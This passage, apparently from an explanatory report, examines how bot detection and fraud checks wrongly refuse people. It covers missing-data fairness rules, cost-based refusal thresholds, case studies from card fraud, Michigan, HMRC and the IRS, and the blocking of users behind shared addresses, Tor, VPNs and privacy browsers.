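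The right weights are hard to find when data are missing not at random, and Zhang and Long note that wrong weights can be worse than none. Their proofs also require every weight to be finite. Someone whose browser never runs the site's script has no chance of leaving a complete record, so no weight can make up for that person's absence. A site that refuses visitors who send too few signals also seldom learns which of them were people, which leaves another gap in its data. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that many fairness methods assume the training data have not been censored in this way, which is mostly untrue in practice.

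Researchers disagree about the fairest way to handle missing values. In *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) removed values from COMPAS, the census data and a set of 1,000 German credit records, setting the proportion missing at 50%. They created all three of Rubin's types of missing data, then either dropped incomplete records or filled them in one of three ways, and trained four types of model on the results. Dropping records was the fairest on average, and filling gaps with the most common value or with values from similar records was the least fair. The type of missing data made little difference.

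Feng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests on COMPAS and census data, flagging missing values did about as well as filling them in when the gaps were random, and clearly better, especially in accuracy, when they were not. They recommend keeping the information about what is missing to make predictions fair and accurate. They also prove that in some cases filling in gaps destroys information that no later step can recover, however much data the designer collects.

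The difference in design explains much of this conflict. Bhatti and colleagues did not try flags, and they tested every finished model on complete records, so their result is about how gaps in past data affect people who have no gaps themselves. A visitor who withholds signals has gaps at the moment of decision, which makes Feng and colleagues' result more relevant to a website. But they measured fairness between groups such as men and women, and a model can treat those groups alike while treating everyone who withholds a signal harshly. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people with many missing values may get less accurate predictions, and ask whether a system should decline to classify them.

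Better guesses about the missing values seem unlikely to solve the problem. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, found that many leading methods learn from the visible values without allowing for how the hidden ones differ. Their correction reduced a standard measure of error by an average of 3%, and only covers data missing at random. *Emputation* (2026) notes that many tests of newer methods delete values completely at random, the easiest case. Even accurate guesses may not improve the final decision much. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.16 to 0.32) between how well a method restored missing values and how well the resulting model predicted. Methods that fill gaps with the final prediction in mind helped mainly when data were missing not at random or conditions had changed since training, and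 the paper warns that these methods may amplify existing biases.

### A rule against using absence

Leemann and colleagues consider the problem from the perspective of the person who withholds information. They distinguish base features, which everyone supplies, from optional features, which people may withhold. In their example of a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app, the base features are the customer's state and type of plan, and the optional feature is a fitness score from the app.

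Their rule, the Availability Inference Restriction, has two parts. The first requires the model to use only the base features when someone withholds the optional feature. A designer could obey this and still penalize people for withholding, by building a separate model for them, with no flag, and fitting it only to their past costs. The second part therefore sets an unusual limit on accuracy. For people who withhold, the model may not be more accurate than the best model that uses only base features and covers the whole population.

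Among all models that obey the rule, Leemann and colleagues prove that one has the smallest average error. They call it Protected User Consent. If Y is the outcome, b the base features and z the optional value, its predictions are:

- if the person withholds z, the average of Y among everyone with the same b, whether or not they shared
- if the person shares z, the average of Y among those who shared, with the same b and the same z

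In symbols, these are E[Y | b] and E[Y | b, shared, z]. The model may use everything it can learn from each signal the person chose to share. Its average error is never larger than that of a model that ignores the optional feature, so the decision maker still has a reason to collect that feature.

The paper illustrates this with a small insurance table, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Three customers in the table live in New South Wales and have a basic plan, so their base features are identical.

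| Fitness score | Actual cost | Ordinary model | Base features only | Protected User Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 3 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| 92% | 5 | 5 | 24 | 5 |
| Withheld | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |

The ordinary model learns that withholding a fitness score goes with a cost of 64, so it quotes 64 to the next customer who withholds one. Under Protected User Consent, that customer is quoted the average of 3, 5 and 64, which is 24, and the two who shared their scores keep their accurate quotes. The three quotes then add up to 32 while the costs add up to 72, leaving the insurer with a shortfall of 40 that someone has to cover. The squared errors total 1,600, compared with 2,402 for the model that ignores fitness scores and zero for the ordinary model.

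To train such a model, Leemann and colleagues change only the training data. They copy every record that has a fitness score, delete the score from the copy and keep the cost. The records without a score now have costs of 3, 5 and 64. A model trained on these records will predict their average cost, 24, because a missing score is no longer associated with high costs. This works with any type of model that can fit the data well.

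When people can share some optional features and withhold others, the full version of the method makes a copy of each record for every combination of values that could have been missing, so a record with three optional values becomes eight. A version that needs less computation draws records at random, favouring those with more optional values, and deletes each optional value with a probability of one half. In either case, a visitor who shares a cookie but blocks the pointer script gets the average for everyone who shares that kind of cookie, whatever else they share.

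Simpler fairness rules don't achieve this. Removing the "missing" flag still leaves the blank, which a flexible model can recognise. Requiring equal error rates for people who share and people who withhold would force the insurer to make worse predictions for those who shared information to get better ones. No correction is needed if data are missing at random given the base features, because withholding then adds no information about the outcome and an ideal ordinary model already satisfies the rule.

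### What the experiments found

Leemann and colleagues tested the method on eight real datasets. They compared three random forests (collections of decision trees). One used only the base features, one was an ordinary forest with missing values replaced by zeros, and one was trained on the copied records. In the COMPAS dataset, the optional feature was the number of previous offences. The base-feature forest gave a favourable prediction to 51.2% of the people who withheld it. The ordinary forest did so for 32.9%, and the forest trained on the copied records for 51.3%. Replacing missing values with an average instead of a zero made almost no difference to the penalty, probably because a single value repeated thousands of times is as easy to recognise as a zero.

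The size of that fall partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. In six of the eight datasets, including COMPAS, they simulated the withholding and made people more likely to hide values that would have counted against them. The other two datasets had real gaps, but one describes a water treatment plant and the other sick horses. Favourable predictions fell in these two by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and 5.2 percentage points. None of the eight datasets therefore shows what happens when real people choose to withhold information.

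The ordinary forest was also more accurate for people in COMPAS who withheld their record, misclassifying 41.5% of them, compared with 44.5% for the protected forest. Many of the people it marked down did have more previous offences. Under the rule, the decision maker gives up this accuracy because people who withhold information haven't agreed to let anyone infer it.

In another test, everyone shared an optional value only if it would improve their result. With base features alone, the error on COMPAS was 42.9%. Adding the optional information lowered it to 36.7% without protection and 40.9% with protection, so the protected model kept about a third of the improvement.

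The correction can also go too far. When the researchers limited the trees to four levels, 80.0% of people who withheld data received favourable predictions with the correction, compared with 65.8% when the model used only base features. The two figures should have matched. A website using a very simple model might accidentally favour visitors who withhold signals, so it should compare their scores with those from a base-feature model.

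### Applying the rule to bots

On the ticket site, the method would copy the 750 transparent visits and delete the signals from the copies. Together with the 250 opaque visits, this makes 1,000 records without signals, of which 300 are bots. If the site has no other information, an opaque visitor's score is then the base rate of 30% rather than 72%. A seller who refuses anyone more likely than not to be a bot would now admit all 250 opaque visitors, of whom 70 are people and 180 are bots.

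The loss is large because missing signals are strong evidence in this example. The rule discards only the information carried by a signal's absence, so the loss shrinks as that information becomes weaker. The next table shows the results of the rule in the earlier scenario, where more and more bots supply the expected signals.

| Share of bots that are opaque | Opaque visits | Bots among them | Bots implied by a score of 30% |
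|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 180 | 75 |
| 15% | 115 | 45 | about 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 85 | 15 | about 26 |

When bots are opaque as often as people, at 10%, the rule loses no accuracy, because a missing signal doesn't help tell them apart. When only 5% of bots are opaque, the rule works slightly against opaque people, because an opaque user's true chance of being a bot is 18%. The rule doesn't affect bots that look transparent.

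However, if the ticket seller stops penalising missing signals, bot operators lose a reason to supply them. In the worst case, all 300 bots withhold signals, and the 370 opaque visits include 300 bots rather than the 111 implied by the score. The rule therefore weakens bot detection least where bots supply signals for another reason, for instance because they run in ordinary browsers or because other sites demand the signals.

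A theorem by Leemann and colleagues seems to answer this worry only if the decision maker is already barred from penalising silence. It states that Protected User Consent has the smallest error of any model, even when everybody withholds strategically, but one of its conditions is that anyone who withholds gets the base-feature prediction. The theorem therefore shows how best to treat everyone else. Its assumption can be reasonable for an insurer. The paper notes that many countries forbid insurers to raise the basic premium for people who don't share data, and that American rules allow only five factors to affect a health premium: location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and number of dependants covered.

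A ticket seller under no such rule could score more accurately by breaking the condition. In the earlier example of cookies linked to past conduct, 70 people and 20 bots had no record, and 30 people and 240 bots had a bad one. If everyone with a bad record deletes the cookie, the silent group contains 100 people and 260 bots, so bots again make up 72% of it, by coincidence. Scoring silence at 72% would give smaller errors than scoring it at 30%, and only the theorem's condition rules it out. The paper also assumes that whatever people share is true, which is not the case when bots forge their signals.

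The choice is less stark when a site has useful base features. Suppose 190 of the 300 bots send requests in rapid bursts, but only 10 of the 700 people do. The site can see request speed even if a visitor doesn't run its scripts or keep its cookies. Under the rule, an opaque visitor who sends bursts scores 95%, and any other opaque visitor scores 14%. The seller can refuse the first visitor for sending bursts and has no reason to refuse the second.

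Even so, the rule protects people only when a value is missing. A VPN user's request still includes an address, which many strangers share and which may have a bad reputation because some of them have attacked websites. A scoring model treats that address as an unfavourable signal, not a missing one. Copying records and deleting signals does not help that user unless the site also treats the address as optional.

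## The cost of refusing a person and the cost of admitting a bot

An opaque visitor who is 72% likely to be a bot is also 28% likely to be a person. The ticket seller can't decide whether to admit the visitor from these probabilities alone, and also has to weigh the harm of refusing a person against the harm of admitting a bot.

### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that a visitor is a bot. Refusing the visitor is a mistake only if they are a person, so the average cost of refusing is (1 − p) × C(wrongful refusal). Admitting the visitor is a mistake only if they are a bot, so the average cost of admitting is p × C(missed bot). Refusing is the cheaper choice when

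p > C(wrongful refusal) / [C(wrongful refusal) + C(missed bot)]

If refusing a person is as bad as admitting a bot, the seller should refuse anyone with more than a 50% chance of being a bot. If refusing a person is four times as bad, that threshold rises to 80%, and the seller should admit the opaque visitor. If admitting a bot is nine times as bad as refusing a person, the threshold falls to 10%.

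In the example of 1,000 visits, default denial refuses 70 people and stops 180 bots. It is therefore worthwhile only if refusing one person does less harm than admitting 2.57 bots (180 ÷ 70). Once bots adapt and only 45 of them stay opaque, that limit falls to 0.64. A seller who thinks refusing a fan is twice as bad as admitting a bot should refuse opaque visitors at first and stop once the bots have adapted.

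The same comparison applies to the rule that admits only visitors whose cookies link to good records. Once bots delete their cookies, this rule stops 260 more bots than a rule that refuses only visitors with bad records, but it adds 100 wrongful refusals. It is therefore the better rule if one wrongful refusal does less harm than 2.6 missed bots. If bots can forge good records, it stops only 20 more bots, and the threshold falls to 0.2 missed bots.

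How sure a website should be that a visitor is a bot before refusing it depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a news site loses 10 cents when it refuses a human reader, and a tenth of a cent when it serves an article to a scraper, a bot that copies pages. It should refuse only visitors who are more than 99% likely to be bots. If one admission lets the scraper copy 1,000 articles, the missed bot costs a dollar and the threshold drops to 9%. On the site's password-change page, a wrongful refusal might cost $5 and a missed bot $500, so even a 1% chance of a bot would justify a refusal.

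### Why most fraud alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. It catches 90 frauds and flags 999 honest payments, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. Declining every flagged payment saves money only if a missed fraud costs more than 11 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Catching all 100 frauds would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%, but wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest payments instead of 1% would raise it to 47%.

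Real card data show a similar pattern. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested the risk scores that the Spanish bank BBVA's existing system gave to 1.852 million payments. At a threshold that caught about 89% of frauds, the scores also flagged 289,124 honest payments, and only 11.7% of the flagged payments were fraudulent. That share would probably be lower in everyday use, because every payment in the test came from a card with at least one fraud, while only about one payment in 7,000 in the bank's full records was fraudulent.

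The researchers then trained a random forest that also used each card's history, such as its average payment and the usual time between payments.

| Model | Honest payments flagged | Frauds missed | Estimated cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scores | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model, tuned to catch 89% of frauds | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New model, tuned to the amount at stake | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

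The version that flagged the fewest honest payments was also the most expensive, because the frauds it missed were much larger. The researchers corrected this by multiplying each payment's probability of fraud by its amount before applying the threshold. The new model then flagged 54% fewer honest payments than the existing scores and missed about as many frauds.

These costs include only the bank's losses. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of all wrongly declined sales would go through at a second attempt, and that the bank would lose only its 1.75% fee on the rest. Declining an honest €100 payment therefore costs the bank about 88 cents on average, while missing a €100 fraud costs it the full amount. By the formula above, the bank should decline any such payment with more than a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent. But if the shop would have made €20 on the sale, it loses €10 on average,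 and including that loss raises the threshold to about 10%. Including the customer's embarrassment at the till would raise it further.

Some industry estimates overstate the cost of refusing real customers. Wedge and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Javelin of $118 billion in wrongly blocked sales, compared with $9 billion in card fraud. A shop loses its profit on a blocked sale rather than the full price, and the customer may pay with another card.

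### What official reviews found

Public bodies sometimes have to review their past decisions and publish the results, so their records are better evidence than industry estimates. Their fraud checks are mostly meant to catch dishonest people rather than bots, but they involve the same choice between delaying an honest person and letting a dishonest one through.

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that some claimants had committed fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review found 93% of these decisions were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that more than 20,000 such cases were reviewed, which implies over 18,000 false accusations. Sander Levin, a member of Congress quoted by Michigan Public (2016), called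 the error rate "outrageous for any government program". The agency's director, Dale (2023), repeated the 93% figure in a letter to the state's Auditor General that also described a $78 million replacement for the system.

The 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong, not the share of claimants the system wrongly accused. As the card example shows, most of a system's accusations can be wrong even if it wrongly flags only a small share of honest people.

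The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It later reviewed about 28,000 further cases that the computer had flagged and staff had helped handle. Of the first 14,454, it overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. This error rate was lower than for the automatic decisions, though the two groups of cases may have differed in ways other than staff involvement.

In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then loses the job. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits. Filling a gap with an average, as many scoring models do, can make an honest claim look like fraud.

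In a British case, the missing signal was a record of families returning to the country. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit, which is mostly limited to families living in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC used airline passenger data to look for claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Between August and October 2025, it opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each one. But the data covered only flights, and included trips that people had cancelled shortly before leaving. A family that flew out and came home by ferry, or across the land border from Ireland into Northern Ireland, left no record of its return in the data.

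In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK. HMRC left this check out of the larger exercise from the start because it had only temporary staff available and thought the check too complicated for them. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reports that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found that 14,400 of those claimants, or 61%, were entitled to the payments it had suspended. In Northern Ireland the figure was 744 out of 826, or 90%.

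The IRS, the American tax authority, holds back a refund when its filters flag the return as possibly filed by a thief in someone else's name. The *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, says the filters selected about 2.6 million returns between 1 January and 18 April 2026. The IRS released 887,000 after the taxpayers verified their identity and 269,000 after checking its own records, and it confirmed 59,000 as identity theft.

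That leaves about 1.4 million unresolved returns. Some probably came from thieves who never meant to answer the IRS's letter, and others from people who never saw it or couldn't get through by phone. The share of holds that were wrongful therefore lies between about 44%, if all of these returns were fraudulent, and 98%, if none were. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) adds that the phone line for verifying identity received 2.4 million calls and staff answered 19% of them.

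### What missed fraudsters and bots cost

Filters with high error rates can still do more good than harm. TIGTA (2026), the inspectorate that oversees the IRS, reports that by 26 February the IRS had confirmed about 19,000 returns as identity theft and kept $138.5 million from going out. That is about $7,300 a return, whereas most people whose refunds the IRS wrongly holds eventually get their money. Even if thieves filed only the 59,000 confirmed returns, holding all 2.6 million would be worthwhile as long as the average wrongful hold did less than about $170 of harm. A few weeks' delay does less harm than that to many people, but it could do much more to someone who needs the refund for rent.

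Identity thieves who get past the checks also harm other taxpayers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that more than 500,000 identity theft victims were waiting an average of almost two years for the IRS to release their refunds or settle their cases. Slow casework accounts for much of that wait, but the victims would have avoided it entirely if the theft had been stopped.

After wrongly accusing thousands of people of fraud, Michigan's unemployment agency made the opposite mistake and lost billions of dollars by paying people it shouldn't have. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says* reports that state auditors found at least $3.9 billion of the $39 billion the agency paid out during the pandemic was improper. Improper payments include honest errors as well as fraud.

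HMRC estimates that its 2025 exercise saved about £60 million, which is roughly £6,500 for each ineligible claimant it found, or about £4,200 for each of the 14,400 people it wrongly suspended. Suspending everyone was better than doing nothing unless the average wrongful suspension did more than £4,200 worth of harm.

But HMRC could have asked claimants before suspending anyone. A month's benefit for one child is about £117, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or under £2 million if each had two. HMRC would have kept nearly all of its savings and avoided most of the wrongful suspensions. In March 2026 it relaunched the exercise in a similar way, restoring the payroll check and giving claimants at least a month to reply. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of those claimants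 ineligible. That share may rise, because in the earlier exercise HMRC generally cleared eligible claimants sooner than it confirmed ineligible ones.

The harm a missed bot does to a website depends on what the bot does next. A bot that takes over an account with a stolen password can spend the owner's money, so missing just one may cost hundreds of dollars. A single fake account usually does little harm, but a thousand of them can make a bad restaurant look popular. Scrapers also do most of their damage through volume. Bots recently made more than half of the requests across Cloudflare's network. If every request costs the same to serve, a site with that share of bot traffic spends more on serving bots than on serving readers.

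Online surveys are especially vulnerable to bots when they measure something rare. Suppose 2% of people take a certain drug, and 50 of 1,000 replies to a survey about it come from bots that answer yes or no at random. About 19 people and 25 bots will answer yes, so the survey's estimate will be 4.4%, more than twice the true rate. This is a good reason to screen replies strictly, but strict screening can also distort the result if the people it wrongly removes differ from those who remain.

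### Why an operator may refuse too many people

Operators can apply the cost formula correctly and still refuse too many people if they count only their own losses. Suppose that when a ticket seller wrongly refuses a fan, the seller loses $5 in fees and the fan loses $50 worth of enjoyment, while a missed bot does $45 of damage. A seller who counts only the fees will refuse anyone more than 10% likely to be a bot. Including the fan's loss raises the threshold to 55%. Once bots have adapted, opaque visitors are 39% likely to be bots, so the seller refuses them all even though admitting them would do less harm overall.

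Sometimes an operator's own interest favors leniency instead. A ticket seller may earn the same fee from a reseller's bot as from a fan, while fans later pay the reseller's prices, so the seller might admit too many bots. Whether an operator is too strict or too lenient therefore depends partly on which mistake harms other people instead of the operator.

HMRC's forecast left out most of the harm its mistakes did to claimants. The forecast return of 14 to 1 compared the fraud and error prevented with the money spent on preventing them, so it did not count a family's weeks without payments. HMRC did expect that some eligible claimants would have to prove their entitlement, but it described this as a "small additional administrational burden". In practice, people who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC bore only part of the cost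 of its mistakes. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 22 pence for every person whose payments it wrongly suspended. It also had to backdate payments and handle more than 22,500 calls.

Wrongful refusals are also easy to miss. During the 2025 exercise, HMRC tracked how many claims broke the rules and how much money it saved, but did not directly measure claimants' experiences. The National Audit Office found that complaints about Child Benefit had not risen while thousands of eligible people were without their payments. HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October because more claimants began to phone, a warning that a website with no phone number would not have had.

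Organizations may count some wrongful refusals as successes. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't answer its letters, and presumably counted any eligible people among them as ineligible. The number of ineligible claimants fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered some of its decisions, but the total would still include claimants who never challenged a wrong decision. Similarly, if a website counts every failed challenge as a blocked bot, it will count a person who gives up on the puzzle as one too.

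A shared vendor can make wrongful refusals more harmful by repeating one mistake on many sites. Suppose ten websites each wrongly refuse 2% of people. If their detectors make unrelated mistakes, about 98% of people can get into at least nine of the ten sites, and almost nobody is shut out of all of them. If all ten buy the same score from one vendor and use the same threshold, the same 2% of people are shut out everywhere. Each site's error rate is 2% in both cases, so no owner would notice the difference. But the tenth refusal does more harm than the first because it leaves the person with no other site to use.

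Shared data can have the same effect. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays other British benefits, is considering how it might use the travel data too. A family whose journey home went unrecorded could then lose several payments because of one gap. But HMRC has told the department what went wrong, and a vendor can correct a mistake for all its customers at once.

### When lost customers correct the mistake

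Businesses have a reason to avoid wrongful refusals, because the people they refuse may take their money elsewhere. In the Javelin research that Wedge and colleagues cite, 26% of shoppers whose cards were declined bought less from that shop afterwards, and 32% stopped buying there. BBVA worked with Wedge and colleagues on a problem that mainly affected honest customers, which suggests banks take such losses seriously. A website that refuses too many people would probably also lose business to a competitor with a better detector.

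Lost business discourages wrongful refusals only if the loss falls on whoever made the mistake. When a bank wrongly declines a card, the shop loses the sale and perhaps the customer, while the bank may lose only its fee. The loss must also be large enough to notice. If a website refuses the 1% of its customers who use Tor, the missing sales may look like an ordinary bad week. And customers can't move to a more lenient competitor if they all use the same vendor's check.

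People filing a federal tax return or claiming Child Benefit can't switch to a competitor with better checks. Pressure to improve the checks has to come from elsewhere, and it can take a long time. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, after phone calls from claimants, press reports and questions from members of Parliament. In Michigan, the 93% error rate became public in December 2016, 16 months after the agency had stopped using the computer to decide cases.

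A private monopoly can be just as hard to avoid. If one company sells all the official tickets for a concert, a fan it wrongly refuses can buy only from a reseller, who may run the very bots the company was trying to keep out.

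## Who gets refused

Websites refuse Tor users more often than other visitors. Tor users have complained about this for years, and researchers have measured it several times. Websites also repeatedly refuse some people who never chose to hide anything and can't tell why.

### People whose provider makes them share an address

IPv4, the older and still common form of IP address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The regional bodies that hand them out had used up their free stock by the early 2010s. Many internet providers have since turned to carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which routes hundreds or even thousands of customers through one address. Customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. The newer IPv6 would solve the shortage, but the switch to it has been slow.

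A rule that counts requests by address treats all these customers as one visitor. If 200 of them are on the ticket site at once and each makes a request every ten seconds, their address sends 20 requests a second. A limit of ten a second then stops half the requests, although nobody has done anything unusual. Blocking the address can do more damage, and Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, warned in 2015 that blocking one shared address as a source of spam could affect a provider's entire subscriber base.

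In October 2025 Cloudflare published research on how websites in its network treat these addresses. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, first had to find them, because nothing in a request shows how many people are behind its address. To collect known examples, they used traceroutes from more than 9,000 measuring devices. A traceroute lists the machines a message passes on its way, and an address from a certain reserved range just after the home router is a strong sign of CGNAT. They also searched the public name records of IPv4 addresses for words such as "cgnat", and used customer and market reports to check that the providers did share addresses. For comparison, they gathered VPN addresses from public directories and by subscribing to VPN services. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of workshop slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, gives the totals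 as 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN or proxy addresses and 878,560 addresses without large-scale sharing.

The researchers then trained a classifier on a 1% sample of web requests to Cloudflare, collected over 24-hour periods. It relies more on the variety of requests than on their volume, because an address shared by a thousand customers sends requests from many kinds of browser to many unrelated sites, whereas a busy scanning program sends many similar requests. The classifier also examines the block of 256 addresses around each address, because providers tend to use whole blocks for CGNAT while VPN addresses are more scattered. It correctly classified 98% of addresses in blocks not used in training, and 96% in independent data from proxies and a mobile provider. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it classified as CGNAT.

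Cloudflare's bot scores marked 4.8% of requests as automated on the median CGNAT address and 4.7% on the median address without CGNAT. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% compared with 13.1%. Addresses without CGNAT tend to carry either mostly people or mostly bots, and the ones that carry only bots raise the mean. CGNAT addresses mix the traffic of many people, so most of them had less than 15% of their requests marked as automated.

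Cloudflare's own scores therefore showed no bias against shared addresses, but the rate limits its customers set for their sites hit CGNAT addresses three times as often as others. A bot score draws on many features of a request, while a rate limit may only count the requests from an address. According to Giotsas and colleagues, CGNAT addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, so a limit that suits one household will often catch them. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes another rule that site owners write, which blocks any session that uses more than two addresses in five minutes. Mobile networks can change a customer's address mid-session, so this rule also catches people who have done nothing to hide themselves.

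Cloudflare sells the bot scores, so it benefits from the conclusion that they are unbiased and that its customers' rules cause the difference. That explanation is plausible, but 4.8% and 4.7% are the shares of requests that Cloudflare scored as automated, and the true shares may differ. If CGNAT addresses really carry fewer bots than other addresses, equal scores would mean the scoring is biased against them. The threefold difference also doesn't show how many people lost access. Some limits delay a page by a second, while others block everyone behind an address for an hour, and some will have stopped real attacks.

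People in Africa and parts of Asia are the most exposed. Decades ago, organisations in North America and Europe received most of the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses. Regions that came online later had fewer addresses for more users, and many people there depend on mobile networks, where CGNAT is common. Giotsas and Fayed found the highest ratios of users to addresses in large parts of Africa and South Asia. CGNAT addresses make up the largest share of all addresses in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African providers also seem to put more people behind each CGNAT address, judging by the number of different browsers seen on each. A ticket seller who sets a per-address limit based on traffic from Canadian homes could shut out much of a Kenyan mobile network without noticing.

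Address scarcity doesn't explain every use of CGNAT. Many networks use it even though they have more addresses than users, and the United States is among the three countries with the most CGNAT addresses, along with Brazil and India.

### Tor users

Tor users also share addresses with strangers, but by choice. Tor publishes a list of its exits, the machines through which traffic leaves the network, so a website can easily block all of them.

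*Do You See What I See?* (2016), by Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, was the first large study of how websites treat Tor users. The researchers tried to connect to almost every IPv4 address, both from Tor exits and from ordinary machines. They repeated the scans at different times and from different places to avoid mistaking a temporary fault for a refusal. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted ordinary connections refused those from Tor. They also requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites and found that at least 3.67% blocked Tor users. Some of these sites blocked Tor deliberately. Others had automatic systems that responded to one person's abuse by blocking everyone who used the same exit.

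A year later, in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017) found that Tor users were blocked, given a CAPTCHA or otherwise treated worse than other visitors on 20% of front-page loads at the 500 most popular sites, much higher than the earlier figure. The rate was higher still when the researchers' program tried to search or log in. Singh and colleagues showed that the simpler program used by Khattak and colleagues had missed many refusals, so the higher figure doesn't show that websites had become stricter.

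Singh and colleagues also collected companies' estimates of how much abuse comes through Tor, which vary widely. Cloudflare had called 94% of requests from Tor malicious, though a writer for the Tor Project questioned whether it had counted all traffic from any exit that ever sent something malicious. Distil Networks put the figure at 48%, compared with 38% for other traffic, which makes the odds that a request is malicious only 1.5 times as high if it comes from Tor. Akamai, which like Cloudflare relays traffic for websites, found that requests from Tor were 30 times as likely to be attacks as other requests, but that Tor users were just as likely as other visitors to buy something.

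Many of the attackers are easy to recognise without blocking Tor. The security firm Imperva Incapsula attributed 48.53% of attacks over two and a half weeks to Tor. When it left out well-known attackers, which a site can identify without relying on the reputation of their address, the share fell to 6.78%. A site that blocks every Tor exit may therefore be refusing many people to stop bots it could have caught in other ways.

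Some public bodies have blocked Tor too. Nájera and Trujillo (2026) write in *Mexican government partially unblocks secure internet* that they found 21 Mexican government agencies refusing connections from Tor in a 2023 study. The government partly lifted the block in July 2025.

Newer figures are scarce, partly because Tor Browser doesn't send its makers automatic error reports. *ReporTor* (Micallef, Cartier and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that lets users report problems anonymously. The five researchers tested it on themselves during a month of ordinary browsing, because Tor users are reluctant to tell strangers which sites they visit. They also describe an earlier experiment by Gallagher and colleagues, in which undergraduates used Tor Browser for a week and reported each time they switched to another browser. The most common reasons were websites that didn't work properly and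 slow connections. The students may not have known whether a site was broken or was refusing them.

### VPN users

VPN users seem to be refused less often than Tor users. Singh and colleagues found 88% of Tor machines on at least one commercial blacklist, compared with 69% and 9% for two VPN services. A VPN user's treatment may therefore depend heavily on which service they choose.

In 2021, two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology compared access to popular websites with and without a VPN. Tutuarima and Roos, in *Measuring Accessibility of Popular Websites when using ProtonVPN*, tried 1,500 sites through each of nine ProtonVPN addresses. On average, 1.12% of the sites, or about 17, blocked the VPN or showed a CAPTCHA, and most of these sites blocked the visitor completely. Biazin do Nascimento and Roos, in *Measuring the Accessibility of Popular Websites While Using Mullvad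 VPN*, found no statistically significant difference on the home pages of 3,000 sites. A difference appeared when they also opened inner pages on 1,000 sites, and health and government sites were among those with high blocking rates. In this second test, the VPN request and the ordinary one could be two or three hours apart, so temporary faults may explain part of the difference.

Both theses probably understate the trouble a VPN causes. Sites have the least to protect on their home pages, and someone who wants a concert ticket must also get through the login and payment pages. Bot traffic has also grown since 2021.

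Some people have little choice about hiding their address. Many people in China pay for proxy services, known as "airports", to reach websites the government blocks. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) reports that the users it surveyed commonly had problems with addresses that websites had flagged. The foreign sites they are trying to reach then block them or show them CAPTCHAs. If they turn off the proxy, they can't reach those sites at all.

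### Privacy browsers

Browsers can hide information about a visitor without hiding the IP address. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes tests of two bot detectors, one from the company DataDome and an open-source one called BotD. The researchers bought about 507,000 visits to a website from 20 bot services. DataDome detected 55% of them and BotD 47%. The researchers then visited the site themselves with several privacy tools, on a Mac, a Linux desktop, an iPad and an Android phone.

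DataDome accepted roughly the first ten requests from the Brave browser on each device and flagged every later one as a bot. The paper puts this at 41% of 300 test requests but doesn't make clear how many came from Brave. DataDome also flagged every request from Tor Browser. BotD flagged no requests from either browser, so a detector can catch nearly as many bots as DataDome without turning away people who use these browsers.

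Brave's protection method may explain why DataDome changed its decision. The browser varies the memory and number of processor cores it reports, but keeps its cookies between visits. A website can therefore see the same cookie from a computer whose hardware seems to keep changing. DataDome's script reads both the cookie and the number of cores, while BotD's reads neither.

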